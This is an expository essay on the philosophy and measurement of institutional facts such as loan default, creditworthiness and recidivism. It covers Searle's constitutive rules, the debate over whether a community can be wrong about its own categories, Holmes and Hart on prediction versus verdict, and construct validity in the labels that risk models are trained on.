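# Predicting institutional facts: whether a model can track creditworthiness, dangerousness and other properties that institutions help to define

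## What an institutional fact is

An institutional fact is a fact that holds only because some community or organisation has rules that make it so, and applies them. For example, it is an institutional fact that two people are married, or that a borrower is in default on a loan. Statistical models now predict many such facts. Lenders use them to forecast who will fall behind on repayments, and courts and parole boards use them to estimate who will reoffend. The methods are much the same as those doctors use to forecast disease, and the forecasts look similar.

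A hospital's model estimates from a scan that a tumour has a 20% chance of being malignant. A bank's model estimates from a loan application that the applicant has a 20% chance of defaulting, and the bank uses this estimate to decide whether the applicant is creditworthy. A surgeon can remove the tumour and a pathologist can examine it. Pathologists do follow conventions in borderline cases, but whether the cells will invade the surrounding tissue does not depend on any hospital's rules or on how anyone defines "malignant".

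*Presumption of Creditworthiness*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes creditworthiness as the likelihood that a person will repay their debts. This plain-sounding definition relies on institutions, because there is no debt without contract law, no late payment without an agreed date, and no default without a threshold for lateness that someone has set. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, contrasts default with having a tumour, which is not a matter of degree in the same way. Lenders commonly treat a customer as a defaulter at three months in arrears, but Hand notes that four months might serve them better if economic conditions changed.

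### Searle's account

The best-known theory of the difference comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) calls a fact "brute" if it needs no human institution to hold. For example, it is a brute fact that the sun is ninety-three million miles from the earth. People need a language and a unit of length to state the distance, but it would be the same without them. It is an institutional fact that Bill Clinton was president when Searle was writing, because the presidency would not have existed without elections, oaths and a constitution.

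Institutional facts depend on what Searle calls constitutive rules, which he distinguishes from regulative ones. A regulative rule, such as the rule to drive on the right, governs something people could do before the rule existed. Constitutive rules, such as those of chess, create the activity they govern. Without them, people could move the pieces but could not play chess. Constitutive rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a note that the government's printing bureau has issued (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C).

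Loan default fits the pattern well. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for banks, and its definition of default includes being 90 days past due on a material balance (*A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios*, 2019). So being that far past due (X) counts as default (Y) for banks that apply the Basel rules (C).

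A knife cuts because of its shape, but a twenty-dollar bill buys things only because people accept it as money. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, calls this second sort of function a status function, and holds that every status (the Y term) brings with it rights, duties, permissions or similar powers. Default brings such powers. For loans secured on property, *The Meaning of Probability of Default for Asset-backed Loans* (2013) places default at the point where the borrower is so far behind that the lender may enforce its security and sell the asset. Until then, the borrower typically has a clear right to catch up. If default falls on the ninetieth day of arrears, the two parties' rights against each other change that day, even though nothing physical need distinguish it from the eighty-ninth.

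Such rules also stack. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle gives the example of sounds that count as a sentence, a sentence that counts as a promise, a promise that counts as a contract, and a contract that counts as getting married. A loan has similar layers. A signature counts as an agreement, the agreement creates a debt, an unpaid instalment puts the account in arrears, and enough arrears count as default. Even a missed payment depends on other institutional facts, because most money, as Searle points out in the same lecture, has no physical existence beyond a bank's record of it.

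Default can depend on people's attitudes without being a matter of opinion because, as Searle points out, "subjective" has two meanings. A judgment is subjective in the first sense if its truth depends on the attitudes of whoever makes it, as with "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens". A thing is subjective in the second sense if it exists only because somebody has certain experiences or attitudes. A pain is subjective in this second sense, but it is a fact that a particular person has a backache. Similarly, money exists because people treat certain things as money, but it is a fact that the note in someone's pocket is worth five dollars. Default, too, depends on people accepting the rules of lending, but anyone with the rule and an accurate payment record can work out whether a given account was in default on 1 March.

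People can also be wrong about such facts, even when they all agree. Barry Smith raised this as an objection in Smith and Searle (2003), *The Construction of Social Reality: An Exchange*, using the example of a forger who floods Albania with fake dollar bills that everyone there counts as dollars. The bills are still fake. Searle replied that they are fake because of further criteria for what counts as a real bill, and that these criteria should prevail over what people happen to do with the paper. (Searle also said there that the formula was a "useful mnemonic" and never a definition; what institutional facts consist in remains disputed.) The same reply applies to credit. If a payment arrives on time and a clerk posts it to the wrong account, everyone at the bank may believe that the customer is in default, and by the bank's own rule they are all mistaken. A forecast of default can be right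 or wrong in the same way.

### The vocabulary of prediction

Suppose a bank wants to lend only to creditworthy people. Creditworthiness is the *construct*, the property the bank cares about. The bank's files don't record it, so the bank picks an outcome it can check, such as whether a borrower reaches 90 days past due within two years of signing. This outcome is the *target*, which the model is to predict. For each old loan, the files hold a 1 if the borrower did so and a 0 if not. That entry is the *label*, and the model learns from thousands of them. The label is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for the construct.

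In the notation of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, X is what the bank knows about an applicant and Y is the target. The ideal risk score is

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the share of people with characteristics x for whom the outcome is 1. The bank turns the score into a decision by choosing a cut-off, for instance by refusing everyone above 15%.

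A model is *calibrated* if its forecasts match the observed frequencies. For example, of the applicants to whom it gives a 20% risk, 20% go on to reach 90 days past due. Calibration is useful, but it relates the score only to the label, not to the construct. One borrower keeps up the payments by running up debts to relatives, and another, who is solvent, withholds payment for three months in a dispute over a fee. The model may be calibrated for both kinds of borrower and still provide little information about whom the bank would be wise to trust.

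The same gap exists in other fields. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe employers who want "good" sales staff but cannot say how to measure a quality such as being personable, so they settle for predicted sales figures. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call this problem "target-construct mismatch" and list it among the recurring shortcomings of using predictions to make decisions about people.

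### Defining an outcome and causing it

An institution can affect a target in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can *define* what counts as the outcome, or it can *cause* the outcome to happen more or less often.

In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 borrowers, each with a forecast default risk of 20%, and 200 of them reach 90 days past due, the bank's threshold for default. Of those 200, 60 pay up before day 120. If the bank moves the threshold from 90 days to 120, the default rate in this group falls from 20% to 14%, though the borrowers' payments have not changed. If the bank instead keeps the 90-day rule and charges these borrowers a higher interest rate, their instalments rise and 40 more of them fall 90 days behind, for a total of 240.

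In both cases the old forecast of 20% is now wrong, but the remedies differ. The bank can work out the effect of the new definition by recounting from the payment dates in its records. To work out the effect of the higher rate, it needs an experiment or a comparison nearly as good, because its records don't show what the same borrowers would have done at the old rate.

The two can also occur together. If borrowers learn that the bank will not act until day 120, some may put off paying their bills, and in that case the change of definition also affects behaviour. Default itself involves both, because the rule gives the borrower a status that entitles the lender to sell the house, and the sale affects what the borrower can pay afterwards.

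The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) draws a further distinction within the first half of this pair, between what sets up a social category and what it takes to belong to it. Epstein's *Social Ontology* (2025) opens with a case that involved both. In 1992 the High Court of Australia ruled that indigenous people could hold title to land that they had occupied since before British colonisation. The permanent buildings and settled customs of the Meriam people, who brought the case, were evidence that they met the conditions for ownership. Why those should be the conditions, and why British common law should supply them, were separate questions about what sets up the category. In credit, the regulators' adoption of the 90-day rule helps to set up the category of default, and three months of unpaid instalments put a borrower in it. Losing a job may be why the borrower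 stopped paying, but it is not part of what default is.

### How much a rule fixes

Most targets of prediction depend partly on brute facts and partly on rules. The table lists six of them, roughly in order from least to most dependent on rules.

| Target | What rules settle | What events settle |
|---|---|---|
| Malignancy | Where pathologists draw the line in borderline cases | Whether the cells invade and spread |
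| Death within a year | The legal criterion of death; the length of the period | Whether the person dies, and when |
| Missed payment | That there is a debt, its amount and its due date | Whether the money arrives |
| Default | All of the above, and how much lateness is too much | How long the borrower goes without paying |
| Rearrest | What counts as an arrest, and who may make one | What the person does, and whether the police find out and act |
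| "High-risk offender" as a legal class | The criteria, the procedure and the duties that follow | Only such facts as the criteria mention |

Parts of this order are debatable. Rearrest comes after default, even though default has the more intricate definition, because an arrest is itself an official act. A borrower can reach 90 days past due without any action by the bank, whereas an arrest requires an officer to make it. People commit offences for which they are never arrested, and the police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing.

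Rules can have a larger share in defining a fact without being arbitrary. According to *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions*, a default threshold is meant to find a "point of no return", past which most late accounts stay late. Lenders look for it by tabulating how accounts move between bands of lateness over, say, twelve months. Whoever sets the threshold at 90 days is making a choice, but one that takes into account how borrowers behave.

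The last row differs from the others because its term has two meanings. In ordinary speech, a high-risk offender is someone likely to offend again, whether or not a court has noticed. In law, it is a status that an authority confers, with reporting duties or closer supervision attached. A model can predict either one, but a model that predicts who receives the legal status may not predict who is likely to reoffend.

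The first question about any such target is whether there is a fact for the forecast to match. There plainly is one when the target is default under a written rule. Creditworthiness is harder, because a person's likelihood of repaying may vary with the size of the loan, the interest rate and the definition of failure, and it is not obvious which of these likelihoods the word refers to.

The available data may not record an institutional fact such as creditworthiness. A bank learns how its accepted applicants turned out, but, as Hand observes, it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have been good customers. More than 32 million American adults have too thin a credit file for a traditional score, and *Presumption of Creditworthiness* reports that lenders generally presume them uncreditworthy. Lenders base this presumption on the lack of a record rather than on any record of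 failing to repay.

Finally, using a model can change the fact it predicts. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the standard mathematics of classification assumes the prediction cannot influence the outcome, Y, but that practice often violates this assumption, as when a college forecasts that a student will drop out and then gives the student extra help. A forecast that a tumour is already malignant cannot make it so, but a bank that responds to a poor score by charging a higher interest rate makes repayment depend partly on the score, and the payment record will not show by how much.

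## What would make a prediction of an institutional fact true

When a lender calls an applicant creditworthy, or a parole board calls a prisoner dangerous, the word can mean at least three things. It may describe a *disposition* (the applicant would probably repay, or the prisoner would probably hurt someone). It may report a *status* under a rule (the applicant meets the lender's written criteria, or the prisoner has the two violent convictions that a statute mentions). Or it may report a *verdict*, a decision by a body with the authority to make it, such as a credit committee or the parole board itself. A model can be built to predict any of these, and a prediction that is true in one sense can be false in another.

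Ruth, an invented borrower, has never missed a payment. Her credit history consists of one credit card that she has had for eighteen months, and her lender classes anyone with less than three years of history as subprime. The lender therefore charges her a higher rate on a car loan, and she pays every instalment on time. Whether the lender was wrong to call her subprime depends on what "subprime" means.

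### Three ways to be wrong

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Similarly, Ruth could be a bad risk without ever missing a payment, because she might have fallen behind if she had lost her job. The claim that she is creditworthy is incomplete unless it specifies the loan, because her chance of falling three months behind might be 3% on a loan of $5,000 at 6% interest and 15% on a loan of $30,000 at 18%. A claim that a man is dangerous must likewise specify his circumstances, since he may be likely to hurt someone if he goes back to his old friends but unlikely to if he lives in a supervised hostel.

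If the lender's model gave Ruth a 20% risk of falling behind, her clean record does not prove the forecast wrong, because it implies that four out of five such borrowers will pay on time. Errors show up only across groups of borrowers, as poor calibration, meaning that the share who fall behind differs from the predicted risk.

Even a calibrated forecast may not settle what Ruth's own risk was. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 borrowers fall behind on their loans, but only 25 of those 200 are among the 500 borrowers who have always paid their rent on time. A model without rent records gives everyone a 20% risk, while a model with them gives 5% to the punctual tenants and 35% to the rest. Both are calibrated, but the second is more informative. An even finer division might separate Ruth from the other punctual tenants, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a final figure that is hers alone.

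If "subprime" is a status, Ruth's later payments don't affect whether she was subprime. She was subprime because she had eighteen months of history and the rule requires three years. A model that classifies her differently is wrong about either her file or the rule. The lender can make the same mistake, just as a bank can post a payment to the wrong account. A model may still assign a probability to her status, but that probability reflects only the information it lacks from her file.

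If "subprime" is a verdict, the model's prediction is wrong when nobody makes the decision it predicted. Suppose a loan officer who may override the rule looks at Ruth's perfect record and gives her the standard rate. A model that predicted "subprime" would be right about her status but wrong about the verdict.

| Reading | What makes "she is creditworthy" true | What makes "he is dangerous" true | What an error by the model is |
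|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | She would probably repay a loan of a given size, rate and length | He would probably commit violence within a given time, under given supervision | Risk figures that do not match how often such people default or offend |
| Status | She meets the lender's criteria | He meets the criteria in the statute | A mistake about the file or about the rule |
| Verdict | The credit committee accepts her | The board keeps him in prison as a danger | A forecast of a decision that the committee or board does not make |

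### Whether calling makes it so

Some sociologists hold that people's classifications have nothing outside themselves to match. Barry Barnes developed this view in 1983, and Bloor (2016), in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, explains it using a coin. According to Bloor, a metal disc is a coin because people call it a coin, where "calling" includes believing it to be one and treating it as one. Someone who calls the disc a coin is referring to its status, which consists in other people's references to it as a coin, and those people are referring in turn to the references of others. Each speaker therefore has something independent to refer to, namely what everyone else does, but all the speakers taken together have nothing independent to refer to.

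Bloor compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. In an example from the sociologist Robert Merton, depositors who believe that a bank is unsound withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton used the idea to explain problems such as bank runs and racial prejudice. Bloor points out that it applies equally when things go well, since a sound bank is sound partly because its depositors trust it. Calling something money also has practical consequences, because people who have nothing that others will call money may not eat.

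On this account, Ruth is subprime because lenders call her subprime and charge her accordingly. One lender can be wrong about her by misjudging what the rest do, but they cannot all be wrong together. When a lender acts on a model's prediction of whether an applicant is subprime, it can therefore affect whether she is. Suppose that ten lenders share a market, and that an applicant is subprime for practical purposes if at least six treat her as subprime. One lender follows a model that forecasts how the market will treat each applicant. That lender's choice decides the applicant's status only when exactly five of the other nine treat her as subprime, so to be accurate the model has to track what the others do.

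Now suppose that six of the market's ten lenders adopt the same model and follow it. If the model outputs "subprime", at least six lenders treat the applicant as subprime, and if it outputs "prime", at most four do. The model would be right every time, even if a coin toss determined its output. Comparing the model with the market's classifications is a real test only if enough lenders classify without it.

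In *Concept Application as Social Activity*, Barnes also argues that past use of a word does not settle how to apply it to new cases. He imagines a society whose members have learned the words "child" and "fetus" from examples, and have so far used "fetus" only for animal embryos. When they first take an interest in what grows in the human womb, some call it a child and others a fetus. Both sides appeal to resemblance, and neither is mistaken, because no scale measures resemblance.

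Lenders face a similar choice with someone who has paid rent for eight years but has never borrowed, because it is unclear whether she has a credit history. A classifier trained on old files will still return an answer, which will depend on the features its builders gave it and how its algorithm measures similarity. The answer may be sensible, but it was not in the old files. Barnes's argument, however, is about words that people learn from examples, whereas a lender can remove this doubt by writing down whether rent counts.

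Mistakes that everybody shares, such as everyone in Albania accepting forged dollars, are the harder problem for the self-referring account. *Institutional Externalism*, a paper on what institutional facts rest on, imagines a football match that team A wins 3–1, but a drug makes everyone believe that team B won. If people discovered what had happened, they would correct the record, and nobody would say that the result had changed.

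The paper also considers contracts, because one could object that a football result depends on physical events, the goals, and that purely institutional facts are different. Few people know what they agreed to when they clicked "accept" on a website, and everyone concerned may have a false belief about some term, yet the text still determines what the parties owe each other. People share only a general willingness to treat laws and contracts as binding if they were made properly, and the documents supply the details.

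A defender of Barnes and Bloor could answer that a document binds only because people treat it as binding. That seems right, but even if only the lenders' shared practice keeps the three-year rule in force, they can all be wrong about whether Ruth falls under it.

Bloor finds a similar mixture of convention and fact in physics. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn noticed that textbooks print tables of predicted and measured values, such as 1.414 beside 1.418. For Kuhn, these tables show readers what the profession counts as reasonable agreement, since there is no outside standard for how close the values must be. In credit, too, somebody has to set a convention for whether a forecast of 20% agrees with an observed default rate of 22%, although the observed rate is a matter of fact under a fixed definition of default.

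### What a community can get wrong about its own categories

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, works out which errors a community cannot make. Everyone could be wrong about what makes something gold, because the nature of gold does not depend on what anyone accepts. Institutional kinds are different. If C is a set of conditions and K is a kind such as money or marriage, Thomasson's principle is that

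if we collectively accept that whatever meets C is a K, then whatever meets C is a K.

When a community accepts a condition for an institutional fact, it sets that condition rather than describing one that already existed. If the lenders in a market accept that a credit history of less than three years is enough to make someone subprime, no research could show that they are wrong.

Thomasson limits this privilege to conditions that are *sufficient* for belonging to the kind. If the lenders also believe that only people who have missed payments are subprime, they are wrong, because Ruth is subprime and has not missed any. The privilege also does not cover causes and effects. Thomasson notes that an economy can be in recession without anyone thinking so, and that people may fail to notice what their own institutions do to them. The lenders could therefore be badly wrong about whether subprime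 borrowers default more often than others.

The privilege also belongs only to the group whose acceptance sustains the kind. Outsiders have to investigate to find the conditions, and they can get them wrong, much as anyone can be wrong about what makes something gold. A model that learns from a lender's past decisions is in the same position. It might infer that the cut-off is thirty months when it is thirty-six.

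*Three Kinds of Social Kinds* (Khalidi, 2015) shows that statuses differ in how much they depend on someone judging that they apply. Money could not exist without people who had the concept of money, but a ten-dollar bill that falls from the printing press into a crack in the floor is still a ten-dollar bill, even if nobody ever thinks about it. A border skirmish might grow into a war without either side considering it one. But nobody is a permanent resident of a country unless officials consider them one. The officials' decision usually settles an applicant's status even if it rests on a mistake, such as believing that she has a criminal record when she has none.

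If a written rule defines default as being 90 days past due, an account can be in default before anyone at the bank notices, so a model can find a default that the bank has missed. Release on parole requires a decision by the board. A prisoner whom the board has wrongly refused is not on parole, however strong his case was, so at most a model can find a prisoner to whom the board should have granted parole.

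Khalidi also distinguishes properties that occur together by convention from those that do so for causal reasons. If a legislature decided that permanent residents must be able to swim 100 metres underwater, all of them would have this ability, and sociologists would have no reason to investigate the connection. It would be a discovery, however, that most permanent residents live in cities. The same distinction applies to what a model learns. A model that predicts "subprime" from a short credit history has learned the lender's rule, and may predict the label with near-perfect accuracy while providing no information about who repays.

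Guala (2010), in *Infallibilism and Human Kinds*, rejects the idea that we cannot be wrong about some features of our institutions. He argues that the theory of collective intentions supposedly behind this idea does not imply it, and that the idea is false even for money, the standard example. Vooys and Dick, in *Money and Mental Contents*, describe Guala's dispute with Searle as one over whether money is whatever people believe to be money or, as Guala holds, whatever acts like it. People have used cigarettes, cowry shells and animal pelts as money because these served as a medium of exchange, a store of value and a unit of account. On Guala's view, if a government declared its notes to be money and nobody would accept them for anything, the declaration would be false.

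Guala, in *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds*, reconciles this with the fact that governments make rules about notes. A bill is a dollar because it came from the government's printing bureau, but that isn't what makes it money, since the euro and the Roman sestertius never met that condition. Likewise, a lender's rule defines the category "subprime at this lender", while "poor risk" is a more general category that lenders care about because it predicts losses. Although the lender cannot be wrong that its rule makes Ruth subprime, it can be wrong that the people who fall under the rule are poor risks.

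The distinction also affects how to read old records. Guala points out that someone who asks whether Genghis Khan was a war criminal may be asking whether he meets today's conditions or whether his society had any such role. He might well meet today's conditions even though no such role existed. A bank that applies its current definition of default to loans from 1990 learns which of those accounts meet the definition, but not whether the lender at the time treated the borrower as a defaulter, which may have affected what the borrower did next.

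Guala accuses Epstein of confusing these two levels. In *Replies to Guala and Gallotti*, Epstein denies this and objects that Guala takes too narrow a view of institutions and of how people set them up. Their disagreement does not undermine the distinction between what sets up a category (its "anchors", in Epstein's term) and the conditions for belonging to it. Epstein also illustrates the distinction with the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel von Pufendorf, who thought that property arises from tacit agreement and that the conditions for owning something therefore vary between societies. A hunter who catches an animal on another person's land owns it in some societies, while in others the landowner does.

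A model trained on ownership disputes in one of these societies would fail in the other, even if it had every fact about the hunt right. Similarly, a model from Ruth's lender would misclassify her at a lender that requires only one year of history. More data about Ruth would not help, because the model would be applying the wrong lender's rule.

### Prophecy and verdict

On one view, a status that an official's decision settles is nothing more than that decision. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, took roughly this view of law in *The Path of the Law* (1897). By "the law" he meant prophecies of what the courts will do. He had in mind a client who cares only about what will happen to him, not about right and wrong. For such a client, having a legal duty to repay a loan means that a court will probably make him suffer if he doesn't. By the same reasoning, "Ruth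 is subprime" means that lenders will charge her more, and it is true because they do.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a comparison to games. People can play a game without an official scorer by applying the scoring rule themselves. If they then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, a player who says "that was a goal" is still applying the scoring rule, though unofficially. The scorer is applying it too, and cannot simply be predicting his own ruling, because he has not yet decided what to rule and a forecast of his decision would not give him a reason for it.

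Hart concludes that a scorer's ruling can be final and still be mistaken. He contrasts ordinary games with "scorer's discretion", a game whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so players could do no better than predict the scorer. Most institutions are not like this, as people's complaints show. *Institutional Externalism* gives the example of a driver who thinks that an officer has fined him by mistake. He protests because he knows that the fine is valid until someone cancels it, but he also thinks that it is wrong, and he needs both ideas to make sense of his protest.

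Even so, predicting what officials will decide is legitimate. A prisoner's lawyer may want to know how likely the parole board is to release him, and a model trained on past decisions can provide the kind of prophecy that Holmes described. If one member of the board is harsher than the others, the model should take into account who is sitting that day. That member cannot use the forecast in the same way, because she has to decide whether the prisoner meets the test in the statute, and her own reputation for harshness is no reason to refuse him.

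A model that predicts the board's decisions perfectly would repeat the board's mistakes if it replaced the board. Suppose that, of 1,000 prisoners, 400 meet the statutory test for release. The board releases 340 of them, wrongly refuses the other 60, and wrongly releases 20 who do not meet the test. A model that forecasts all 1,000 decisions correctly would get 80 cases wrong if it took over and decided them the same way. A second model applies the statute correctly every time, so it agrees with the board in only 920 cases. Anyone who compared the two models against the board's past decisions would therefore choose the first.

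Hart thought that legal rules have a core of clear cases and an uncertain edge where officials must choose, so he would not have accepted the example's assumption that the statute has a right answer for every prisoner. A word like "dangerous" leaves many cases uncertain. In those cases the second model has no correct answer to predict. As Barnes argues about new cases, somebody has to decide how to extend the word, and past decisions do not determine how. A statute may also make release depend on the risk that the prisoner will commit a serious offence. His legal status then depends on his disposition, which a board can misjudge even when it applies the rule conscientiously.

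Once the model has replaced the board, there are no further board decisions for it to forecast. Its output is the verdict, so it cannot be false as a prediction of the verdict. It can still be wrong about whether the prisoner meets the test, provided someone can check it against the statute and overturn it. If nobody can, the arrangement has become a version of scorer's discretion. On Hart's account, as Guala summarises it, a rule stays in being partly because people are ready to criticise departures from it, which they cannot do if they have no way to detect them.

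Ruth's case is simpler because her lender's rule has a number in it. She can ask the lender to check her file. If it shows eighteen months of history, the lender applied its rule correctly and made no mistake about her status. Her better complaint is that a short history is a poor sign that someone will fall behind on payments. To support that complaint, she would need evidence about how other people with short histories have repaid, including those whom lenders turned away.

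## How creditworthiness and dangerousness become labels in data

To label borrowers, a bank has to decide which event counts as failure, how severe it must be, and when the observation period starts and ends. A parole agency that wants to predict who will reoffend has to make the same decisions. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the property that decision-makers care about and Y for the recorded outcome that a model predicts in its place. In its examples, loan default stands in for creditworthiness, rearrest for recidivism, and the cost of medical care for medical need.

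### From payments to a default column

Most banks start their definition of default from the Basel rule of 90 days past due on a material balance. Under the Basel definition, a borrower is also in default once the bank considers full repayment unlikely unless it takes a step such as selling the collateral. Unlike the 90-day test, this criterion requires judgment, so two banks could judge the same borrower differently.

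Even the 90-day test leaves much to decide. Marcus, an invented borrower, signs a three-year loan and pays on time for eleven months. He then loses his job, stops paying and reaches 90 days past due in month 15. He clears his arrears in month 17 and repays the rest on schedule.

| Label | Marcus's entry |
|---|---|
| Reached 90 days past due within 12 months of signing | 0 |
| Reached 90 days past due within 24 months of signing | 1 |
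| Reached 180 days past due within 24 months of signing | 0 |
| Was 90 days past due at the end of month 24 | 0 |
| Cost the lender money over the life of the loan | 0 |

All five entries are correct, but a model trained on the second column learns to predict failure for people like Marcus, while a model trained on any other column learns to predict success.

A longer window catches more repayment problems, but it makes the data older. A bank that trains a model in December 2026 with a 24-month window can use only loans signed by December 2024, because later loans haven't run for the full 24 months. Lenders also have to decide what to do with accounts that fell 60 days behind and recovered. Some leave these out of the training data as "indeterminate", which makes good and bad borrowers look easier to tell apart than they are.

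The date on which a measurement period starts can also affect the result. Britain's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling month that began when the person submitted the claim. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recount Human Rights Watch's finding that a claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so receive less benefit. Each payment was recorded correctly, but the month's start date caused the error.

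### From behaviour to a recidivism column

Labeling dangerousness takes an extra step. Agencies usually replace it with recidivism, meaning a return to crime, and then have to choose a sign of it that their files contain. The common choices are a new arrest, charge or conviction, or a return to prison.

Suppose a man named Daniel leaves prison on parole. In month 8 the police arrest him for shoplifting, but prosecutors decline to charge him. In month 14 he misses several meetings with his parole officer and goes back to prison for three months. In month 26 the police arrest him for assault, and prosecutors charge him the same week. A court convicts him in month 31.

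| Definition of recidivism | Within two years | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest for any offence | 1 | 1 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 |
| Conviction | 0 | 1 |
| Return to prison for any reason | 1 | 1 |
| Arrest for a violent offence | 0 | 1 |

After two years, Daniel is a recidivist under two of the definitions, one because of an arrest that did not lead to a conviction and the other because he missed meetings, which is not a crime. Neither the arrest nor the missed meetings have much to do with whether he is dangerous. The assault does, but it isn't counted because it falls outside the two-year window.

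Measured reoffending rates depend heavily on which event counts as reoffending. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics followed people who left prison in 30 states in 2005. Within five years, police had arrested about 77% of them, and courts had convicted about 55%. About 28% had received a new prison sentence, and about 55% had gone back to prison for either a new sentence or a violation of parole or probation. A tool calibrated to arrests would give these people an average risk of about 77%, while one calibrated to new prison sentences would give them about 28%.

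Counting convictions instead of arrests excludes some people who did nothing, but it also excludes offenders whose witnesses failed to appear. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that some American courts use, has a broad definition based on arrests. According to Jacobs and Wallach, its documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Under that definition, arrests for shoplifting and armed robbery both produce a label of 1.

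### What it takes to measure something nobody can observe

Psychologists had already faced this problem with tests of intelligence and personality. They usually checked a test by picking a *criterion*, an outcome the test should predict, and measuring how well scores correlated with it. This is enough if the criterion is all anyone wants to predict. A bank that cares only about the 90-day mark can compare its scores with the list of borrowers who reached it.

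Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, consider the case where no single criterion is accepted as an adequate definition of the quality being tested. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to support the claim that the test predicts sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead.

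In Cronbach and Meehl's example, the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career plans. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does. No single correlation establishes that the scores reflect anxiety. That interpretation depends on a *nomological network*, the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations.

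A theory of creditworthiness might claim that creditworthy people keep some savings, pay their rent on time and recover quickly after losing a job. If a credit score predicts whether borrowers will fall 90 days behind on their payments but predicts none of these other things, it may be a poor measure of creditworthiness.

People can come to trust a measure more than the criterion they first used to check it. They originally trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. But thermometers agreed with one another, and with melting points, much better than people's sensations did, and now nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. Cronbach and Meehl call this a "bootstraps" effect. The same could in principle happen with a credit score. If it predicted rent arrears, unpaid phone bills and bankruptcies better than the 90-day label did, it would be reasonable to regard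 the label as the cruder indicator.

All this requires people to agree on roughly the same network. If one researcher counts only overt assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that a test measures aggression may convince only the second. Similarly, a parole board that takes "dangerous" to mean violent and a legislature that also includes drug dealing will not accept the same evidence.

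Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself, so the same score may be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. He says an interpretation can fail because the measure leaves out part of the construct or because it picks up something irrelevant, as when a history exam in difficult English partly measures reading ability. Default labels have both problems, since they miss borrowers who repay by borrowing from relatives and include solvent borrowers who default over a disputed fee. Arrest labels likewise leave out undetected crime and pick up police activity.

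For Messick, the consequences of using a score are also evidence about what it means. Suppose a credit score leads lenders to refuse most young applicants. Young people may default more often, or the score may penalise short credit histories that have little to do with repayment. In his view, the first would be a problem for social policy and the second a defect in the measurement.

The Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues Mellenbergh and van Heerden thought that this had made validity too complicated. In *The concept of validity* (2004), they say that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. In *Validity and Truth*, they express the same idea by saying that a test is valid if it is true that its scores measure the attribute.

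This differs from the older view in two ways. First, a test can be valid before anyone has evidence that it is, just as early thermometers responded to temperature before physicists could explain why. Second, no pattern of correlations can make a test valid if the attribute doesn't exist. A nomological network might fit the data well even if no single attribute called creditworthiness explains people's savings, rent payments and loan repayments. These may be correlated only because all three are easier for people with steady jobs.

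Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to machine learning. They argue that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its label as the same thing, because their usual test is whether a model predicts the label on new data. Social scientists also ask whether a measure is *reliable*, meaning that it gives similar results for similar cases. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next, and it is hard to believe that the teaching changed that much. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which the table applies to a score presented as a measure of the risk of reoffending.

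| Aspect | What to ask about the score |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the label cover all of reoffending, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with measures of reoffending that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they vary with something that is not reoffending, such as where police patrol? |
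| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that the model did not use? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they support what criminologists have other reasons to believe about reoffending? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to people when courts use the scores? |

Agreement between tools is weaker evidence of validity than it seems. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools trained on arrests, because all of them share the same fault. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) extends the framework beyond scores for people to language models that act as judges.

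### When there is nothing further to miss

These theories fit some labels better than others. Jacobs and Wallach begin with height, where the usual model is

measurement = true height + error.

If the errors are random and average to zero, the average of many measurements approaches the person's true height. The error term makes sense because the person has a height that any single measurement can differ from.

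Once the written rule for default and Marcus's payment dates are known, there is no further fact about whether he was in default in month 15. Checking again gives the same answer unless a clerk made a mistake the first time. Averaging over possible definitions of default, such as 30, 90 or 180 days overdue, does not approach a true value, because none of them is an imperfect measurement of the others. If a bank finds that a 90-day threshold predicts its losses better than a 60-day one, the 90-day threshold is more useful but no more accurate.

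Borsboom's definition also fits such labels awkwardly, because it requires the attribute to cause the measurement. Under the rule, being in default means being 90 days past due, so it does not cause Marcus to be 90 days past due. His status could be said to cause the entry in the bank's database, and in that sense the database measures it, but then the only possible measurement errors are clerical.

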